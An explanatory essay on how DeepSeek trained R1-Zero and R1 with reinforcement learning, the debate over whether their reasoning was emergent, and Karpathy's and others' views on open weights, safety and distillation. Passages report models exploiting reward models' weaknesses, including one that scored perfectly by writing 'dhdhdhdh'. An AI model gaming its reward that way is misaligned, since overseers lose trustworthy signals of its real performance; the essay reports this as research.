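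DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% (about 5 problems) to 77.9% (about 23), according to the revised text of the paper. When the model answered each problem 16 times and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%. The 77.9% and 86.7% scores were both well above the average human contestant's.

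R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. The model increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. DeepSeek's most famous example comes from an intermediate version working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra, the model interrupts itself and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too, and found that the word "wait" had suddenly become more common in the model's reflections.

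The example is charming but somewhat weak as evidence. In the passage DeepSeek printed, the model goes back to the original equation and squares both sides, exactly as it had the first time. It re-checks its work but doesn't come up with a better approach. The AIME scores are much stronger evidence that the training worked.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek made R1 by alternating imitation with trial and error. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then ran RL with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output more readable.

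Next, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples made up of these answers and other material. Karpathy's post calls this method "crude RL". A final round of RL covered general requests as well. Since no rule can score an essay, DeepSeek trained reward models, neural networks that predict which answer a judge would prefer. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the reward models' weaknesses.

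Other developers got similar results. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up, White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, in The Batch, reported that the Chinese model Kimi k1.5, released at about the same time, also developed its own problem-solving strategies through RL, though its developers had first fine-tuned it on long chains of thought. OpenAI had achieved such results earlier with o1, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind that model. Karpathy had named o1 alongside DeepSeek, so part of what he called new was that someone had documented the process in public.

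### Was the reasoning really emergent?

Karpathy was right to call R1-Zero's backtracking "emergent" if the word means that nobody showed the model how to backtrack during its RL training. But the word can also suggest that the ability did not exist before that training, which is much more doubtful.

The argument began within days, and *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* recorded an early exchange. A commentator called Thebes asked why such an obvious method had suddenly started to work, and suggested that people had spent years posting models' chains of thought on the internet, so V3's training data contained enough of them for RL to build on. Another commentator, Prithviraj, disagreed. He had tried RL with checkable rewards on models from GPT-1 and GPT-2 in 2019 to a Qwen model in 2024, and thought that base models had improved while "the RL is constant". Neither had tested the explanation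 on V3, but both attributed the change to pretraining, which Karpathy's post classed as imitation.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from several base models before any RL and found that V3-Base already produced "aha moments". RL may therefore have made self-reflection more common and more useful, but it did not create it. Longer answers are also not always a sign of better thinking. The researchers traced some of the growth in length to a flaw in common versions of the algorithm, which spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. A long wrong answer then loses less per token than a short one, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers.

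Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a second challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many.

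An invented example shows how this can happen when RL makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. A base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises the success rate on A to 95%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that sometimes solved B, so its success rate on B falls to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), while the trained model can still solve only A.

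The base models could have gotten some answers right by guessing, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read chains of thought for some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning behind correct answers. A stronger objection is that they mostly studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero, and that the training runs may have been too short to produce anything new.

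Researchers at Nvidia tested the second possibility in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weakest, and little or not at all where it was already good.

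These results are compatible. A base model has trained on so much familiar mathematics that RL mostly has to pick out its best habits. An unfamiliar puzzle leaves more to discover, and practice on easier cases can raise the chance of success on a harder one until a group of answers contains a correct one. ProRL shows that long RL can extend a model's abilities, but its model was small and had already learned to reason by imitating R1 before the experiment began, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened in R1-Zero.

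The AIME gain is still real. A user who asks a question once wants that one answer to be right, and a base model that gets it right somewhere in 256 attempts is of little help unless something can identify the correct attempt.

Karpathy's claim that a model could *never* learn these strategies by imitation needs more correction, because the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs learned to reason that way. Willison (2025) reported that what most surprised Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about R1 was that about 800,000 samples were enough to turn other models into reasoning models. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* mentioned a test by Alex Dimakis in which 17,000 samples were enough to beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. So models can copy the strategies once another model has found them. Karpathy's reason was about human labellers, though, and it may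 still hold for examples written by humans. DeepSeek similarly left out supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

### "Sucking supervision through a straw"

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that "reinforcement learning is terrible" but that everything before it was much worse.

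His complaint follows from the advantage formula. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. RL then raises the probability of every token in those three answers, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. A long attempt gets only one score, at the end, and the algorithm applies it to every token. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". An R1-Zero answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and the accuracy reward provided at most one bit of information about the whole answer. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token.

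The method works anyway because the errors partly cancel out. Useful steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training makes them more likely overall, though this takes millions of answers. Karpathy said a human would instead review a solution and work out which parts had gone well.

Karpathy explained that the obvious remedy, rewarding each step rather than only the result, is hard because the judge would normally be another language model, and a model in training will find ways to exploit its errors. In one case he described, the scores suddenly became perfect because the model had started to write "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as a flawless solution. He thought one could train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek used its reward models, mixed with rule-based rewards, for 400 steps and stopped there for the same reason.

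Karpathy had expressed this worry before R1. In August 2024, in a post that Willison quoted, he dismissed the reward models used in chatbot training as "just a vibe check" and wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. DeepSeek's rules for mathematics and code provided the real rewards he had been asking for, though not in an open domain. This helps reconcile his excitement in January with his complaint in October. He also repeated the January post's central claim to Patel, saying that RL can discover solutions "that a human might never come up with", and called this incredible.

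Karpathy changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about the analogy. In January he had found both types of learning in children and used games as his examples. In October he said that humans hardly use RL for intellectual tasks such as problem-solving, only for simpler motor skills like throwing. He also called the field's years of RL on games, including OpenAI's, "a misstep", because a model needs the knowledge from pretraining before it can learn much from rewards. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reported that he also considered AlphaZero a poor guide because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. In these remarks, which fit the later research well, he gave pretraining much more of the credit than he had in his January post.

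By December he saw RL with checkable rewards as the main change of the year. In his review of 2025, which Willison quoted, he called it the "de facto new major stage" of training and cited the R1 paper for examples of the strategies that models "spontaneously develop". He wrote that these strategies look like reasoning "to humans", and he put "reasoning" in quotation marks. In January he had said that the older methods could never produce such strategies, but in the review he said only that it would be very difficult.

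Over time he added a limit on where the method applies. In November 2025 he listed three conditions for a task that a model can practise: the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. In April 2026 he used this to explain why people disagreed so much about how good AI was. OpenAI's voice mode still got simple questions wrong, while its best coding model could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. He said this was partly because businesses pay more for programming and AI companies put more of their staff on it, and partly because software tests pass or fail, whereas good writing is much harder to score.

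## What Karpathy valued in open weights, and the objections

Karpathy said much less about openness than about compute or reinforcement learning. Between March 2024 and March 2026 he made a handful of remarks on it, mostly in passing or in answer to a question, and never developed them into an argument for releasing weights. They touch on three benefits that people often treat as one. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they like, researchers can learn how its developer made it, and it is harder for a few companies to control the technology.

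### Running a model and studying it

Karpathy's post of 26 December 2024 called V3 "an open weights release of a frontier-grade LLM", as quoted in Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. He had already insisted on the term in a March 2024 talk at the venture capital firm Sequoia, *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, where he objected to people calling Meta's Llama models open source. He said that publishing only the weights was "kind of like tossing over a binary for an operating system". A binary is a finished program that a computer can run but a programmer cannot easily read or rebuild. He reserved "open source" for models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also released the training data and code.

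His complaint was partly practical. If a hospital tries to add medical knowledge to a model by training it further on medical text alone, the model gets worse at everything else. The remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which a hospital with only the weights doesn't have. Karpathy wanted Meta to go further, and guessed that it was squeamish about what its data contained. V3 also falls short of his standard because DeepSeek kept its data private, though the model came with what Interconnects called a "detailed technical report".

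Karpathy stressed R1's documentation most. In his February 2025 video *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, he explained that OpenAI and other companies had experimented with reinforcement learning for some time without discussing it publicly. He considered the R1 paper a big deal because DeepSeek discussed this work publicly and gave many of the details others needed to reproduce the results. This benefit does not depend on open weights, since DeepSeek could have published the same paper without releasing the model.

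Some people were nervous about typing sensitive information into a Chinese company's website. Karpathy pointed out in the video that they could instead use R1 through American companies that hosted it, such as Together AI. Near the end, he showed a leaderboard on which DeepSeek ranked third, and called it "kind of unprecedented" for a developer to release such a strong model with open weights.

He noted one more difference. R1 showed users its whole chain of thought, while OpenAI showed only short summaries. He thought OpenAI was partly worried about distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A competitor that could read the full reasoning might recover much of the performance by imitating it. Karpathy offered this as an explanation and did not criticise OpenAI for it. Users liked R1's visible reasoning, and according to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking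 More Transparent*, its popularity put pressure on Western developers to show theirs. (Google had already done so with a Gemini model some weeks earlier.)

### "A very poor track record"

Karpathy's longest answer about open models came in an interview on the No Priors podcast, which Ma (2026) dates to 20 March 2026 in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. The host, Sarah Guo, asked how close open models were to the frontier and whether they could stay close. According to Versolexis's machine-made transcript, he estimated that they were six to eight months behind, after an earlier gap of 18 months. He compared them to Linux, the free operating system, which succeeded because the industry wanted a common platform that everyone felt safe using. He said the comparison was weak in one respect, because training a large model takes a lot of capital.

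Karpathy expected closed models to keep the hardest work, such as Nobel-level research, while open models took over simpler uses and trailed the frontier by some months. He was not hoping for open models to win, but he liked this arrangement because he was wary of all intelligent systems being closed. He said centralization "has a very poor track record", and when Guo asked whether he meant in political and economic systems, he said yes. According to another summary of the *No Priors* interview, he had Eastern Europe in mind. He also wished for more frontier laboratories, so that two or three people would not make the most important decisions behind closed doors.

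Karpathy had already raised this concern at Sequoia in 2024. He said he was hesitant about "five megacorps taking over", because artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work, would magnify whatever power they had.

Karpathy gave a reason for his preference, but he did not explain how a model that is six months behind restrains the leading company. He also did not mention misuse in his answer to Guo. He didn't claim that anyone had designed the arrangement, saying that "by accident, we happen to be in a good spot".

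### Who has the chips to run it?

In January 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that free weights do not distribute power to all of humanity but that "they distribute it to the compute-rich". The hardware requirements support his argument, and they have grown since. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, according to Latent Space (2026). The table assumes one byte per parameter, chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the price of $30,000 per chip that Nathan Lambert used to estimate DeepSeek's costs.

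| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 104 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 671 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Chips needed to hold them | 9 | 35 |
| Price of those chips | $270,000 | $1.05 million |

These are minimum figures, since a working system also needs memory for the text it is processing. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve them, usually with some loss of quality. Either way, very few individuals can run such a model at home.

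The best reply is that they don't need to. Any company that owns or rents enough chips can offer an open model, whereas a closed one also requires the developer's permission. Several hosts can then compete to serve the same open model, and a customer who distrusts one host or is cut off by it can switch to another. This was Karpathy's point about Together AI. Having several hosts makes access more secure, but customers still have no say in what the next model is like, and whoever owns the largest cluster can still run the most copies. Roon also argued that DeepSeek's free app and website did more to distribute intelligence than the weights did, which is probably true if measured by the number of people reached.

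Karpathy's own bet on compute makes Roon's objection harder for him to dismiss. In the March interview, though, he suggested that volunteers could lend their computers to a shared search for better ways of training models, much as Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to study proteins. A contributor might have to try 10,000 changes to find a good one, but others could check that one with little computation, so the contributors would not have to trust each other. Karpathy thought such a swarm might even outperform the frontier laboratories. But he had no finished design, and he warned that running code from strangers is a security risk.

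### Nobody can recall the weights

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had collected the first outside tests of V3, objected on safety grounds. A section of his post *On DeepSeek’s r1* is titled "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to other people's copies.

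DeepSeek's own service used a filter to censor topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, but R1 ran without that filter when another company hosted it. Many Western users welcomed this. But a host can drop a filter against dangerous requests just as easily, and further training can remove much of the caution that a developer has trained into the weights.

Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked publicly that January whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers. Many of the replies were abusive. One person said he had met a former DeepSeek intern and had to explain what an "AI doomer" was. That is weak evidence about the company, but DeepSeek was also aiming to build AGI and release it openly, and Mowshowitz could find no plan for doing so safely. He was worried about R1's successors more than R1 itself, which he was using for a large share of his own questions.

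Karpathy's March remarks contain a partial reply. He wanted the open model to stay a little behind the edge of capability, where things are new and unexplored. If open models trail by six to eight months, a dangerous ability should appear first in a closed model, which its developer can still restrict. Other people then have those months to prepare, though the delay helps only if they use it. Karpathy did not discuss the trade-off this creates, in which a smaller gap gives users a better alternative to the closed laboratories but gives others less time to prepare.

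In *Import AI 397*, Jack Clark of Anthropic drew a different lesson from the 800,000 samples that had taught other models to reason. He wrote that AI capabilities had taken "a one-way ratchet forward", and that a government that wanted to control such models would now have to control chips and electricity and also stop chains of thought from leaking out of the companies that served the models. OpenAI had hidden its models' chains of thought, but anyone could now download R1 and generate as many as they liked.

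Clark was right that nobody could undo the release, but how much difference it made is less clear. The policy analyst Dean Ball had bet that a Chinese company would reproduce o1's approach within three months, because the method was only an algorithm and no company can keep an algorithm to itself for long. DeepSeek's paper also let others generate reasoning data without R1, as Clark acknowledged. The gains from using R1's outputs were also limited, since the models DeepSeek trained on them were roughly as good as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, and not as good as the best. Clark was describing a policy problem more than condemning DeepSeek, whose boldness he praised.

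### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, in breach of its terms of use. The investor Vinod Khosla said one of his start-ups had found that DeepSeek's model made the same mistakes as o1.

Karpathy's video explains why a model that names OpenAI as its maker was not necessarily trained on OpenAI's outputs. He asked Falcon-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi, who had built it, and it answered that OpenAI had. He said many people would conclude that its developers had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, but the web has so much text about ChatGPT that "OpenAI" is a likely answer for a model that nobody has taught its own name. Shared mistakes are better evidence of such training, but two models can also pick up the same mistakes from the same web pages, including pages where people have posted ChatGPT's answers.

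The charge is also harder to support for R1's reasoning than for DeepSeek's data in general. OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them through the public service. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without any fine-tuning on examples. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's ordinary answers elsewhere in its training. If so, it broke OpenAI's terms, but the R1 paper's main result would still hold.

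The Trump administration soon responded to the accusation, warning that such copying had to stop. Distillation is a standard technique. DeepSeek had used it to make small reasoning models from R1, and R1's licence let others do the same. But OpenAI objected to a competitor distilling its models without permission.

This complaint is about how a company trained a model, and it would apply equally if the company kept the weights closed. But it affects Karpathy's forecast that open models will keep following a few months behind. Tunguz, an investor, suggested in 2026 that closed models might drive the industry forward while open ones rapidly copy them. To the extent that the copying is literal, closed labs can widen the gap by showing less of their models' work, and the alternative Karpathy wanted would partly depend on the companies it was supposed to balance.

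### Open weights in 2026

In January 2025, Ball wrote that DeepSeek looked so impressive partly because it was one of very few excellent teams still publishing detailed frontier research. He called this "a soft power loss on America's part" and blamed a culture of secrecy, encouraged by constant comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that secrecy might still be the right strategy. Mowshowitz thought it was the right strategy and that DeepSeek had given away more than the prestige was worth.

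By July 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that he now warned that dominance by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". The two positions are compatible, since a country can publish more research without giving away its best models, but Ball's new employer sold access to closed models. His warning also doesn't apply to Karpathy's view, because Karpathy had expected closed models to stay ahead and had been content with that.

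Kimi K3 prompted Ball's post. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. Outside rankings were similar. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that it placed second on the Vals AI index and third on Artificial Analysis's, and judged that no open model had been so close to the frontier since R1. DeepSeek's newer models stood out for their price. In a July comparison by Tunguz that assumed nine input tokens per output token, V4 Flash cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2, while the typical leading open model cost only about 15% less.

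These results are consistent with a gap of months rather than years, but they don't measure it, because a ranking only gives K3's position on a given day. Measuring the gap would require knowing when a closed model first reached the same scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July.

The politics of open weights is less settled than the technology. After R1 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen asked what countermove the Chinese Communist Party would make, and Mowshowitz expected the party to find open AGI incompatible with its control. Eighteen months later, Moonshot could still publish K3's weights. In the United States, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, used a July podcast, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), to oppose a growing push to restrict open models. He argued that open models were critical for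 security, innovation and competition, and like Karpathy he worried about a handful of laboratories dominating the field.

The same month, OpenAI signed a public letter on open weights, despite rumours that it would not and despite Ball's post, while Anthropic did not sign, Latent Space reported. Karpathy had joined Anthropic in May, two months after the No Priors interview, so readers cannot tell from the interview whether he agreed with Anthropic's decision. He had also told Guo that people inside a frontier laboratory cannot say certain things and feel pressure to say others, and that he felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" outside one. By his own account, then, both his statements and his silence about open weights will be harder to interpret while he works at Anthropic.
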